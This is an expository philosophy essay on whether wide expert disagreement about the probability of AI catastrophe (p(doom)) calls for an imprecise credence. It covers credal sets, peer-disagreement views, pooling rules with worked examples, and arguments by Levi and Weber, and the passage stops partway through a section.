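# Should wide expert disagreement make your own probability imprecise? The case of p(doom)

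## What does it mean for a credence to be a range?

In philosophy, a credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is a little more likely than not has a credence of about 0.55 in rain. According to the classical theory, Bayesian epistemology, a rational person has one such number for every proposition she can consider. A rival theory, imprecise probability, allows a rational person's credence to be a range of numbers instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) lists uses for the theory in fields from statistics to engineering.

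The choice between the two theories matters for p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People use different definitions and time limits, and experts' estimates range from about one in a hundred to well above one in three. Someone who learns this could adopt a single number or take the range itself as her credence.

Suppose three experts give probabilities of 1%, 10% and 40% for the same AI catastrophe by the same date. A reader with no estimate of her own learns these figures, and when a friend asks for her p(doom), she replies "1% to 40%". She could mean several different things by that, and most of them are not imprecise credences.

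### Sharp and imprecise credences

Bayesians describe a person's beliefs with a probability function, which assigns a number to each proposition under three conditions: no number is below 0, a proposition that must be true gets 1, and if two propositions cannot both be true, the number for "one or the other" is the sum of their separate numbers. Let D be the proposition that the AI catastrophe happens. A function that assigns 0.10 to D must assign 0.90 to the proposition that the catastrophe does not happen. A credence that is a single number is called sharp, though many writers say precise.

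An imprecise credence is a belief state represented by a set of probability functions, called the person's credal set. Suppose that someone's credal set contains three functions, which assign D the values 0.01, 0.10 and 0.40. A proposition's lower probability is the smallest value the set gives it, and its upper probability is the largest, so D has a lower probability of 0.01 and an upper probability of 0.40. The same functions assign not-D the values 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, so its lower probability is 0.60. The lower probability of not-D is always 1 minus the upper probability of D.

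The philosopher Isaac Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, also requires the set to contain every weighted average of its members. Adding the weighted averages of the three functions makes the credence in D the whole interval from 0.01 to 0.40. Other theorists dispute this requirement, but it doesn't change the lower and upper probabilities.

A credal set is often pictured as a committee. Each member has a sharp credence in every proposition, and the committee as a whole represents one person's state of belief. In the version Jennifer Carr (2019) describes in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, the committee decides by unanimous vote. Mahtani, in *Imprecise Probabilities*, says without the metaphor that whatever holds across all the functions in the set holds for the person. All three members put D below 0.5, so the person thinks the catastrophe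 will probably not happen. But the members disagree about whether D is more likely than a six on one throw of a fair die, which has a chance of about 17%. The members at 1% and 10% think D is less likely and the member at 40% thinks it is more likely, so the person has no view on how the two compare.

Having no view about which of two events is likelier is different from thinking them equally likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the corresponding attitudes toward goods by whether a small improvement to one good would settle the preference, and the same test works for probabilities. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, 13 of them black. A person with a sharp credence of 13% in D thinks the catastrophe exactly as likely as drawing a black ball. If a black ball replaces one of the white ones, that person will think the draw likelier. The committee still has no view at 14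 black balls, or at 30. All three members agree that the draw is likelier only when the urn holds more than 40 black balls.

A credal set also contains more information than a list of ranges. Let E be the proposition that the catastrophe happens within the next ten years, a period that ends before the experts' date. Suppose the three members assign E probabilities of 0.5%, 4% and 20%. The range for E, 0.5% to 20%, overlaps heavily with the range for D. But each member assigns E a lower probability than D, so the person considers E less likely than D. The two ranges alone don't show this, which is why the definition uses sets of functions instead of sets of numbers.

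The committee also votes on actions. Suppose a precaution costs 5 units and prevents a loss of 100 if D is true. It is worth taking if one's credence in D is above 5%, so the members at 10% and 40% vote for it and the member at 1% votes against. If it cost half a unit, all three would vote for it, and on Carr's account rationality would then require the person to take it. Defenders of imprecise credences disagree about what she should do when the committee splits.

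### What "1% to 40%" can mean

The reader may only be reporting what other people think. The range from 1% to 40% is then the spread of the three experts' estimates, and she could state it correctly even if her own credence were 70%, or if she had none. In that case her reply does not really answer her friend, who asked for her own p(doom).

She may instead mean that several sharp credences are reasonable on the available evidence, a view called permissivism. Titelbaum and Kopec's *Plausible Permissivism* defines it as the position that different rational agents may take different attitudes towards a proposition on the same body of evidence. Richard Feldman introduced the opposing view, the Uniqueness Thesis, which holds that a body of evidence "justifies at most one attitude toward any particular proposition". On Roger White's later, slightly stronger version, there is always exactly one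 rational attitude. A permissivist might answer "10%" and add that a neighbour with the same evidence who says 25% is making no mistake. The range covers what different people may reasonably think, and her own credence is one point in it.

Or the range may express the reader's doubt about her own judgement. She thinks that the evidence supports a particular credence but cannot tell which one. Carr argues that murky evidence never requires more than uncertainty about which credences are rational, and that someone with this uncertainty can still have a sharp credence in D. Suppose the reader gives a probability of one half to the evidence supporting 1%, and one quarter each to its supporting 10% and 40%. One principle that Carr mentions, though her argument does not depend on it, would set the reader's credence in D at the weighted average, 0.5 × 1% + 0.25 × 10% + 0.25 × 40% = 13%. The reader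 would then answer "13%, but I'm far from sure that 13% is the credence I ought to have".

People can be unsure what their credences are, as well as what they should be. Levi describes this with the metaphor of a black box, which he adapts from the statistician I. J. Good. On the black-box reading, the functions in a set are rival hypotheses about one sharp credence that the person has, or is committed to having, but can't identify. The reader would then say "some figure between 1% and 40%, I can't tell you which".

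She has an imprecise credence only if the range itself is her credence. "1% to 40%" is then her complete answer. If her friend asks where in the range she really stands, she has nothing further to report, however much she introspects. Levi calls this the permissibility reading. She may use any probability function in the set to work out the expected value of her options, and none of them is the true one. Aidan Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, compares a marble with a cloud. The marble has a definite mass that a poor set of scales may fail to register. The cloud has no exact boundary, so any measurement of its mass would be somewhat imprecise, however good the instrument.

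### Why a spread is not yet an imprecise credence

A spread of expert estimates is different from an imprecise credence, though the two are easy to confuse here because the experts' three figures are the same as the three committee members'. Mahtani calculates that the probability that the top card of a shuffled pack is a red picture card is 6/52, or about 11.5%. Suppose three people who have not done the calculation guess 1%, 10% and 40%, the same figures as the AI experts. Anyone who knows what is in the pack should still have a credence of 6/52, and the guesses give her no reason to widen it.

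An imprecise credence can also look right when nobody disagrees. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Adam Elga (2010) imagines a stranger who pulls three objects out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should an onlooker be that the next object will be more toothpaste? She has no statistics about what such people carry, and the case has no obvious symmetry to guide her. Elga considers 54%, 91% and 18% and sees no reason to choose any of them. He grants that a range such as 10% to 80% is a very natural answer, but he goes on to reject it.

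So a person who turns the experts' spread into a range of her own needs a reason to think that their disagreement shows that the evidence does not single out a number, and a reason to think that her credence should match the evidence in this respect. Levi supplied part of an argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a set of probability functions represents a group whose members disagree better than any single function can, and that an individual can be in conflict in the same way as a group. But the claim about individuals does not follow from the claim about groups. The set of three functions may describe the three experts very well as a group while the reader, having heard them all, settles on 10% and feels no conflict.

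### SHARP and UNSHARP

Elga states the dispute about rational credences as two contradictory theses. UNSHARP is: "It is consistent with perfect rationality that one have unsharp degrees of belief." SHARP is: "Perfect rationality requires one to have sharp degrees of belief." UNSHARP is true if even one perfectly rational person could have one imprecise credence, on any subject. Elga denies that this is possible, because of how such a person would bet. Someone who disagrees with him would still have to show that p(doom) is a subject on which a perfectly rational person's credence could be imprecise.

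Elga deliberately words UNSHARP cautiously. Many of the writers he opposes, including James Joyce and Levi, go further and hold that some evidence makes a sharp credence unreasonable. If they are right, and if three conflicting estimates are evidence of that kind, the reader would be wrong to say "10%". UNSHARP alone only allows her to say something else. Carr rejects the stronger view and argues that sharp credences are always rationally permissible. This claim is weaker than SHARP because it allows a rational person to have an imprecise credence.

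SHARP does not imply that the evidence permits only one number. Elga allows that more than one probability function may be rationally permissible given the same evidence, so long as each is sharp, though he concedes in a note that this combination may have difficulties, which he does not pursue. Uniqueness does not imply SHARP either, because an imprecise credence is a single attitude and could be the one that the evidence justifies. The reader of the three estimates could therefore accept both claims, either one alone, or neither.

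| | The evidence justifies exactly one attitude | The evidence may justify several attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Rational credences are always sharp | One number is right, say 12%, whether or not anyone can identify it | 8% and 15% may both be reasonable, but each person must have one number |
| Rational credences can be imprecise | The one right attitude may be the range 1% to 40% | One reasonable person may hold 1% to 40% while another holds 10% |

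SHARP and UNSHARP are both about ideal reasoners, so people who give a range because they are in a hurry, or because human minds have limited precision, are not evidence for or against either. Lyon gives the example of someone with five seconds to say how confident they are that 1,000 tosses of a fair coin will land heads 425 times. "Less than 1%" is a sensible reply from someone who knows the formula, but with a little more time they could calculate the exact figure. Carr accepts that in creatures like us there is typically no real psychological difference between a credence of 0.8 and one of 0.8000000000000001, but she sets this aside because psychology tells us little about what rationality demands.

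Defenders of imprecise credences make the bolder claim that even a reasoner without human limits should sometimes have them. On Elga's account of their position, even if the onlooker at the toothpaste bag had all the computers and brain upgrades she could want, it still seems that she would be wrong to have a very precise credence. Levi writes that "even superhumans" ought not always to have sharp credences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both camps treat sharp credences as an ideal of some kind but disagree about why people fall short of it. Defenders of sharp credences blame limited computing power and self-knowledge, while their opponents think that an agent without those limits could still lack the evidence that a sharp credence needs.

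The same check applies to the reader's "1% to 40%". Suppose she had unlimited time to think about the three estimates and received no new evidence. If she should then settle on some number, her range was a provisional version of a sharp credence and is not a counterexample to SHARP. If the range would still be a rational response, SHARP is false.

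## What single number could the experts' estimates yield?

A reader who wants to replace "1% to 40%" with one number could average the three estimates to get 17%. Whether that is the right number depends on how much each expert's opinion should count. Philosophers have mostly argued about this for a simpler case, in which two "epistemic peers", people with the same evidence and equal competence on a question, come to different answers.

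### How much should a disagreeing opinion count?

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, imagines two friends at a horse race. One becomes confident that Horse A won and the other becomes equally confident that Horse B did, although beforehand each thought the other just as good a judge. Elga argues that each should now think the two of them equally likely to be right. If you could reasonably be 70% confident in your own verdict whenever you disagreed, then after many races, with no outside information about the results, you would be extremely confident that you had the better record and were therefore the better judge. Elga calls this absurd, because comparing verdicts gives you no evidence about who made the mistakes. He thinks it would be just as absurd if you had in fact judged the races better.

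He calls his position the equal weight view and states it in terms of conditional probability, the probability of one thing supposing that another is true. Before you work through a question or hear an advisor's answer, you have some probability that you would be right if the two of you disagreed in certain circumstances. If you then do disagree in those circumstances, that should be your probability that you are right. For example, if you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and you would have expected her to be wrong in 80% of your hot-weather disagreements, then when you disagree on a hot day you should be 80% confident that she is wrong.

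"Equal weight" applies only to people one counts as peers. Elga's principle also covers advisors one thinks better or worse than oneself, and he says it "does not in general call for simply averaging" the two sets of probabilities. In a note, he extends the principle from verdicts to degrees of belief. It implies that a reader of the three estimates should have the credence in the catastrophe that she would have had beforehand, supposing that three such experts would say 1%, 10% and 40%.

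Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, comes closer to averaging. He thinks you should explain the disagreement without relying on your own reasoning about the disputed question, then move towards the other person's credence to the extent that your own error is as good an explanation as theirs. Two forecasters with the same data, the same training and equally good records might put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%. Neither has an independent reason to favour herself, so both should move to about 50%. Under Christensen's condition, you also couldn't dismiss the expert at 40% merely because you find a catastrophe hard to believe.

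Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects the equal weight view, which he takes to require splitting the difference, so that an agnostic with a credence of 0.5 in God's existence and an atheist with a credence of 0.1 would both move to 0.3. In one of his cases, two people have the same evidence, but one has a credence of 0.7 and the other's is slightly lower. Each has recognised all along that the other's credence is reasonable, and Kelly sees no reason why either should move. A defender of equal weight can reply that the case is impossible, but this reply depends on the Uniqueness Thesis holding even for very small differences in credence, where Kelly finds it least intuitive.

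Kelly also objects that if the distribution of opinion alone determines what is rational, people can make badly founded beliefs reasonable by telling each other what they believe. He proposes the Total Evidence View instead, on which the rational response depends on both the original evidence and what the peers make of it. Someone who has read the evidence correctly may therefore move less toward her peers' opinions than someone who has misread it. Elga would ask how she could know that she is the one who read it correctly. He and Kelly disagree about whether judging well can entitle a person to extra confidence when she has no independent sign that she has done so.

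Views like Kelly's, on which people may sometimes keep their original opinion, are called "steadfast". They don't support using a range, since a steadfast person with a credence of 10% stays at 10%. The reader also has no opinion of her own to keep. On Kelly's view, she should return to the experts' arguments, and if she could follow them and found the case for 1% by far the strongest, she could reasonably end up well below the average.

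Conciliation, the policy of moving towards those who disagree, has faced repeated criticism since these papers appeared. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, concedes that it can give incoherent advice when people disagree about how to respond to disagreement. He therefore adopts a partly conciliatory view, which recommends conciliating on many matters but not on this question. According to Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, one critic wrote an "obituary" for conciliationism in 2014 and another found "no hope" for it in 2024. Justin defends it by separating it from the more general question of whether evidence that you may have reasoned badly about a subject should change your belief about that subject. He regards that question as unsettled and argues that conciliation probably follows if the answer is yes.

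### Four rules and four answers

A reader who accepts that all three estimates should count still needs a way to combine them. The arithmetic mean is (1% + 10% + 40%) / 3 = 17%. Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, calls this method linear pooling and allows unequal weights that add up to 1. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, from the lowest estimate to the highest, the result is 11.5%. The median is 10%.

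The other common average is geometric, which is easiest to calculate here using odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The experts' odds are 1/99, 1/9 and 2/3. The cube root of their product is about 0.091, which corresponds to a probability of 8.3%. For a yes-or-no question with equally weighted experts, this method is the same as what Pettigrew calls geometric pooling.

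Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose a rule called Upco, which multiplies the odds without taking a root. The three experts' odds multiply to 2/2673, a probability of about 0.07%, which is less than a tenth of the lowest of their estimates.

The rules also respond differently when one estimate changes. Suppose the most optimistic expert had said 0.01% instead of 1%:

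| Rule | 1%, 10%, 40% | 0.01%, 10%, 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 17% | 16.7% |
| Median | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| Product of odds | 0.07% | 0.0007% |

If one expert's estimate drops from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand, the arithmetic mean barely moves, because it depends mostly on the expert at 40%. Whether this is desirable depends on whether an expert who gives the lower estimate knows something that an expert who gives the higher one does not.

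Easwaran and colleagues list several defects of arithmetic averaging. The result can depend on the order in which a person hears the estimates. If she hears 1%, then 10%, then 40%, she averages the first two to get 5.5%, then averages that with 40% to get 22.75%. If she hears them in the reverse order, she ends at 13%. She can avoid this by averaging everyone's estimates afresh each time, but then she has to remember how many people have already contributed to her credence. The result can also depend on whether she updates on other evidence before or after averaging, and averaging can lose judgements of independence that all the experts share.

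### When multiplying makes sense

The product of odds is exactly right in some cases, though it looks absurd for p(doom). Suppose three doctors each begin with a credence of 50% that a patient has a certain disease. Each runs a different test whose errors are independent of the others', and their credences fall to 1%, 10% and 40%. All three tests counted against the disease, including the one that left its doctor at 40%. Someone who learns all three results has more evidence against the disease than any one doctor, and her credence should be about 0.07%.

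Easwaran and colleagues call this effect synergy. In a case they take from Christensen, two doctors independently reach credences of 0.97 and 0.96 that a dose is correct. Averaging would lower the more confident doctor's credence, although she has just learned that a colleague agrees with her. Multiplying the odds raises both doctors' credences to about 0.998. *Upco* can also be justified as a way to pool evidence. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) argues that when the opinions concern objective chances, using the rule amounts to adding the other person's evidence to one's own. It adds that laypeople can sometimes use the rule to resolve disagreements between experts.

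If the experts share their evidence, multiplying counts the same evidence several times. Two people who know that a die is fair both have a credence of 1/6 in a six, which is odds of 1/5. The rule would move them to odds of 1/25, a credence below 4%, though neither has told the other anything new. Experts on AI risk share less evidence than these two people but more than the three doctors, since they have read many of the same papers and know many of the same arguments. The rule also takes 50% as the neutral point, so it counts an estimate of 40% as evidence against the catastrophe, although most people would be more worried after hearing an expert give that estimate.

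Easwaran and colleagues offer repairs for both problems. The neutral point, or "break-even point", can be the credence that everyone would have from shared background knowledge alone. If people planning a beach trip in Southern California all know that it is sunny 80% of the time, they learn nothing new from a friend's estimate of 80% for Saturday. If the reader and the three experts would all have started at 10%, the 10% estimate changes nothing, the 40% estimate counts in favour of the catastrophe, and the 1% estimate counts against it more strongly, which gives a combined probability of 5.7%.

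For people who share all their evidence, the authors suggest applying the rule to the question of what that evidence supports. They imagine two forecasters with the same data who are sure that it supports either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain. One forecaster is 75% confident that it supports 60%, so her credence in rain is 55%. The other is 75% confident that it supports 40%, so his credence is 45%. When they learn each other's credences, their opinions about the evidence cancel out and both move to 50%. If both had started at 55%, they would have become 90% confident that the evidence supports 60%, and their credence would have risen to 58%. It could never pass 60%, however many such forecasters agreed.

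The arithmetic mean has its best defence when the reader thinks that the three AI experts have the same evidence, that exactly one of them has judged correctly what that evidence supports, and that each is equally likely to be that one. The weighted average that Carr mentions then gives her a credence of 17%.

### Treating the estimates as data

Each rule gives a sensible answer under some assumptions about the experts. Bayesian conditioning builds those assumptions into the calculation. In this approach, which Valsecchi (2018) describes in the survey *Learning from Experts*, the listener treats an expert's stated probability as experimental evidence, much as she would the reading of an instrument whose workings she doesn't understand. Easwaran and colleagues regard conditioning as the correct standard for anyone who has the necessary credences, and offer their own rule only as a shortcut.

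The reader needs a starting credence in the catastrophe and a likelihood ratio for each report. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the expert would give her estimate if the catastrophe were going to happen, divided by the probability that she would give it if it weren't. By Bayes' theorem, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratios. Suppose the reader starts at 5%, which is odds of 1/19. She thinks an estimate of 40% is four times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, an estimate of 10% is equally likely either way, and an estimate of 1% is half as likely if the catastrophe is coming. Her new odds are 1/19 × 4 × 1 × 1/2 = 2/19, a credence of about 9.5%.

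The reader's view of each expert's reliability affects the result through the ratios. If she thinks an expert's estimates are unrelated to the truth, the ratio for that expert's report is 1 and the report doesn't change her probability. If she thinks an expert exaggerates every danger, the ratio for a high estimate from that expert is only a little above 1.

The calculation accounts for overlap between the experts in the same way, because the reader must judge each report in light of those she has already heard. Suppose she discovers that all of the 1% expert's information came from the other two. After hearing those two, she learns almost nothing from the third report, so its ratio should be close to 1 instead of 1/2. Her odds are then 4/19 and her credence is about 17%. Unlike successive averaging, the calculation gives the same answer whatever order she hears the reports in.

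If the reader's starting credence and likelihoods are single numbers, conditioning on the experts' estimates always yields a single number, however widely the estimates vary and however many experts there are.

### Does one number hide the disagreement?

One might object that "17%" leaves out the most important thing the reader has learned, which is that the experts disagree. She could give the same answer if all three had said 17%, and that is surely a different situation.

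A person with sharp credences can represent the difference between the two situations, because her probability function includes both her credence in the catastrophe and her credences in it given various new findings. Philosophers call a credence resilient if relevant new evidence would change it little. The reader's credence is the same in both situations, but its resilience differs.

Suppose that in the first situation all three experts put the probability of catastrophe at 17%, and the reader is sure that their shared evidence supports this number. In the second they say 1%, 10% and 40%, and she gives each a one-third probability of having judged the evidence correctly. Suppose also that a warning sign might appear within a year. The unanimous experts all give it a probability of 25%, while the disagreeing experts give it 5%, 20% and 50% respectively. In both situations, the reader's own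 probability for the sign is 25%. To keep the calculation simple, assume that the sign affects her probability of catastrophe only by changing how much she trusts each expert.

If the sign appears, the reader whose experts all agree stays at 17%. The reader whose experts disagree now thinks the expert at 40% is ten times as likely to be right as the expert at 1%, and her credence rises to about 29%. If the year passes without the sign, her credence falls to about 13%.

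Further research is also worth more to the reader whose experts disagree. Suppose a precaution costs 20 units and would prevent a loss of 100 units. At a credence of 17%, she shouldn't buy it, because her expected loss without it is only 17 units. Now suppose a research project could establish which expert had judged the evidence correctly. If it was the expert at 1% or the one at 10%, she would still go without the precaution and face an expected loss of 1 or 10 units. If it was the expert at 40%, she would buy the precaution for 20 units. Her average cost would be (1 + 10 + 20) / 3, or about 10.3 units instead of 17, so she should be willing to pay up to about 6.7 units for the research. The reader whose experts are unanimous should pay nothing for it.

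So the reader can answer her friend's question with "17%, but I would change my mind quickly, and I'd pay to find out more" without losing any of the information in the experts' disagreement.

Agreement does not guarantee resilience, though. Easwaran and colleagues discuss a coin that is either fair or biased two to one towards heads. Someone who is 60% confident that it is biased has 60% credence in heads, so several people who all report 60% may all be unsure which coin they have. Likewise, three AI experts might all say 17% because each is undecided between 1% and 33%. Their unanimous estimate could move as far in response to new evidence as an average of conflicting ones.

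### Where do the likelihoods come from?

The reader's answer still depends heavily on assumptions that she may have no good way to choose. The table below shows how heavily, by combining the adjustments that Easwaran and colleagues propose. The three experts' estimates are 1%, 10% and 40% in every case. The starting credence is both the reader's own credence before she hears the experts and the estimate that an expert would give without further evidence. The columns show how many independent experts the three count as, given the overlap in their evidence.

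| Starting credence | Worth one expert | Worth two experts | Worth three experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.3% | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 6.9% | 5.7% |
| 5% | 8.3% | 13.5% | 21% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 45% | 88% |

If the three experts together count as only one, the starting credence cancels out and the result is the geometric mean of their odds. If they are fully independent, the same three estimates can support a credence of 0.07% or 88%, depending on the starting credence. The 88% follows from the assumptions, though it looks bizarre. Someone who starts at 1% learns that one expert found no further reason for concern, while the other two found independent evidence, one strong enough to raise 1% to 10% and the other to raise 1% to 40%.

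Hardly anyone would start with a credence of 50%, and nobody who knows the field would treat the experts as fully independent. But it is hard to say whether 5% is a better starting credence than 10%, or whether three particular experts should count as one and a half independent experts or two. That choice alone moves the answer by several percentage points. Easwaran and colleagues doubt that real people have the likelihoods needed to condition on experts' estimates. With just two propositions and two peers whose credences come in steps of 0.1, there are already more than 300,000 possibilities to consider, and nobody has prior opinions about what someone she has just met will say. They also leave open whether any simple formula can correct for correlation between experts' opinions.

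Choosing an averaging rule instead doesn't avoid the problem. Pettigrew proves that the arithmetic mean minimizes the average squared distance from the experts' estimates, and that geometric pooling minimizes a different measure of distance, from information theory. So an argument for one of these measures would also support the matching rule. But he says that on their own his results "support no philosophical conclusion".

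A permissivist who defends sharp credences can let the reader settle on 8% while her neighbour settles on 17%. The reader would still have to admit that her figure depends partly on a choice for which she has no evidence. She might try to avoid the choice by dividing her confidence among the rules. Giving a quarter each to the arithmetic mean, the median, the geometric mean and the product of odds would yield 8.8%. But she would need a reason for those weights, and if she has no reason to prefer one rule to another, she probably has no reason to weight them equally either.

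## Why might unresolved disagreement call for a range?

The reader can turn 1%, 10% and 40% into one number in several ways, and she has no good reason to prefer any of them. Many philosophers would say she hasn't missed anything. They think her evidence is too unspecific to support any one number, so her credence shouldn't be one number.

### The evidential argument

Two premises lead to this view: that a person's credence should be no more definite than her evidence, and that some evidence does not single out a number. If both are true, some credences should be imprecise.

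Elga illustrates the second premise before he attacks the conclusion. Someone who has tossed a biased coin thousands of times, and has seen 83% of the tosses land heads in no particular pattern, should have a credence very close to 83% that the next toss will land heads. Someone with hardly any evidence about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even should still have a credence near 50%. The onlooker at the bag of toothpaste and jellyfish also has little evidence, but hers doesn't support any particular number. So scarce evidence isn't necessarily unspecific in the relevant sense. Elga also mentions John Maynard Keynes, who wrote of matters such as the price of copper twenty years ahead that "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". The probability of an AI catastrophe seems more like Keynes's example than the coin.

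Evidence can be definite about one question and indefinite about a closely related one. Levi borrows an example from Daniel Ellsberg's work on decisions, an urn holding 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. On Levi's proposal, someone drawing a ball at random has a sharp credence of 1/3 in red, because she knows the proportion of red balls. Her credences in black and in yellow each cover everything from 0 to 2/3, but her credence that the ball will be black or yellow is sharp, at 2/3.

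Elga collects several statements of the first premise. Scott Sturgeon, a philosopher, holds that sharp evidence warrants an exact attitude and that fuzzy evidence, which he thinks is the usual kind, warrants "at best a fuzzy attitude". Peter Walley, a statistician, thinks beliefs should be indeterminate when there is little evidence, "to reflect the lack of information". James Joyce says the range should contain the value given by every credence function "that the evidence does not exclude". Levi adds that a person can decline to give a number without being confused about her own mind, because she may have reached a "very clear and cool judgment" that any number would be arbitrary.

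Joyce also argues against choosing a number anyway. Suppose your coin comes from a factory that makes coins of every possible bias, and you have no idea how yours is biased. A credence of 50% in heads looks natural because you have no more reason to expect heads than tails. Joyce's objection, which Carr quotes, is that if you spread your credence evenly over the possible biases, you must give a probability of 17/101, about 16.8%, to getting fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses. The chance of rolling a one on a fair die is 1/6, about 16.7%. You must therefore think it a mistake to bet on rolling a one instead of on getting fewer than 17 heads, though the two probabilities differ by only 1/606. Joyce doubts that anyone's evidence about such a coin could justify that judgment.

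The reader who averages the three estimates is in much the same position. With a 17% credence in the catastrophe, she must think it slightly more likely than rolling a one on a fair die. Nothing the experts told her seems to support such a fine comparison.

Whether expert disagreement makes the evidence unspecific depends on what "unspecific" means, and according to Carr, defenders of imprecise credences use the term in two ways. Some count evidence as unspecific unless it settles the objective chance of the event. By that standard, the reader's evidence about AI would call for a range even if all three experts had said 17%, so their disagreement would be irrelevant. Others reserve the term for evidence that strongly supports opposite conclusions, or that is very incomplete. Carr's examples include a trial in which both sides argue compellingly from detailed evidence, and entrenched disagreement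 among experts who have the same evidence. The experts' disagreement about p(doom) could make the evidence unspecific in this second sense.

Even so, wide disagreement doesn't by itself show that the evidence is too unspecific to support a single number. People who guess at the probability of drawing a red picture card may disagree widely, though their shared evidence fixes the answer. Each of the three AI experts looked at the evidence and gave a number. If the reader adopts a range because she thinks the evidence is unspecific, she disagrees with all three about that, and she must explain how their disagreement with one another could show that she is right.

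### Suspending judgement between probabilities

Levi (2002) has a separate argument about how a person can change her probabilities for a good reason, and it does not depend on how specific the evidence is. *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View* begins with ordinary belief. Someone who believes a hypothesis and meets a serious challenge to it can't settle the matter fairly while assuming either that the hypothesis is true or that it is false. She has to suspend judgement and then inquire.

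Levi thinks a sharp credence is "just as opinionated" as a full belief. If someone with a credence of 10% meets a serious challenge from someone at 40%, she should retreat to a state that rules out neither. A single probability function can't do that, so her new state must contain more than one. He compares the demand for sharp credences to forbidding people to suspend judgement about a hypothesis when no principle of logic or rationality favours either side.

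Levi (2007), in *Probability Logic and Logical Probability*, describes how two people can begin a joint inquiry. They first limit themselves to the beliefs they share. They then treat as permissible every probability function that either would have considered permissible given those beliefs, together with the weighted averages of these functions. If the three AI experts did this, they would begin with a range from 1% to 40%.

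A defender of sharp credences can reply that 17% is neutral too, since it gives the three experts equal weight. It also leaves the question open, because later evidence can still move the reader towards any expert's view. Levi could answer that the experts also dispute the weights. The expert at 1% would not agree to begin an inquiry by giving one chance in three to the view that 40% is right. The reader needs a starting point that all the experts can accept if she wants to referee their dispute, but not if she only wants to form the best opinion she can.

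Levi also allows inquirers to narrow a wide range before they run an experiment, so long as they don't prejudge its result. His reason is that someone who regards every distribution over a set of rival hypotheses as permissible will never reject any of them on statistical evidence. He recommends starting an inquiry with a range but leaves open how soon the inquirers may narrow it.

### Spreading the difference

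Weber (2021), in *Conciliatory Views on Peer Disagreement and the Order of Evidence Acquisition*, argues that disagreement itself shows people that they have misjudged their evidence. In his main example, Richard's credence that Pete will drink more than three beers tonight is 1/4, and Siena's is 3/4. They know Pete's habits equally well and have predicted his drinking equally well. Splitting the difference would take them both to 1/2.

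Weber thinks that this answer misses something peculiar to evidence from disagreement, and he gives the example of a history professor. The professor seems to remember that Julius Caesar died in 42 BC, looks it up, and finds that it was 44 BC. He should change his mind, but he was reasonable to trust his memory until then. The same holds if he learns that his memory for dates has recently become unreliable.

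Suppose the professor studies all the relevant data and concludes that Caesar would have ruined the Roman Empire if he had lived another ten or twenty years. A colleague studies the same data just as carefully and concludes the opposite. On conciliatory views, Weber says, both should learn that the data were less conclusive than they thought and that they should never have drawn their conclusions. He calls this the "retrospective aspect" of evidence from disagreement, a term he takes from the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio. He thinks conditioning can't represent this kind of learning, because it adds a new fact to a person's old evidence, whereas a disagreement gives her reason to reassess that evidence.

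So Richard learns from Siena that 1/4 was never a rational response to what he knew about Pete. Weber then asks what Richard should believe instead. Richard can conclude from the disagreement that at least one of them has misinterpreted the evidence, but not that every credence except 1/2 is wrong, so the disagreement gives him no reason to choose 1/2. Weber thinks that Richard and Siena should become agnostic about which credence is correct, rather than adopt a single credence to represent their agnosticism. He calls this "spreading the difference", and it leaves both with the whole interval between their two credences. Neither should have a more definite opinion about how much Pete will drink tonight.

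The equivalent interval for the three AI experts runs from 1% to 40%. Weber makes an exception for disputes that people can easily settle, for instance by redoing a sum. If two peers get different totals, they know that their evidence makes one particular total certain, but not which one. For each of the two totals, their credence should be the pair {0, 1}, without the values in between. Nobody can check the experts' estimates of p(doom) this way, so the exception does not apply to them.

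Weber also rules out adopting one of the peers' credences. Elkin and Wheeler had already proposed a similar use of credal sets, but they allowed this. Weber objects that if no such credence was rational before the disagreement, discovering the disagreement can't make it rational.

Weber's argument depends on the claim that peers with different credences can't all have judged the evidence well. A permissivist can deny this and say that Richard and Siena were both reasonable. Kelly could accept that at least one of them misjudged the evidence, but it doesn't follow that Richard did. If Richard read it correctly, Kelly would say that he still has some reason to stay near 1/4. Weber assumes here that some conciliatory view is right and asks what it implies, without trying to refute Kelly.

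Even people who accept conciliation face another problem. Suppose that 100 experts estimate p(doom), one saying 1%, one saying 40% and the other 98 saying 10%. The average is about 10.2%, but spreading the difference still gives 1% to 40%, as it did with three experts. Another estimate can widen the range but can't narrow it. Weber discusses a related difficulty in a note. A peer might deserve less than equal weight, and then we would want to mark some credences in the set as more likely to be right, but he doesn't see a plausible way to do this. This doesn't trouble him, because he thinks equal weight is the best conciliatory view anyway. But giving each of the 100 experts equal weight would seem to strongly favour 10%.

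### Does it matter which comes first?

Weber's second reason for preferring ranges is that averaging can give different results depending on whether people do it before or after they learn something else, as Easwaran and colleagues also note. Suppose Richard and Siena are detectives. Let H be the proposition that the butler is the murderer, and let E be the proposition that the gardener saw the butler in the billiard room just before the crime. A credence in H given E is the credence in "H and E" divided by the credence in E.

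| | Richard | Siena | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| H and E | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| H given E | 1/2 | 3/4 | 5/8 |

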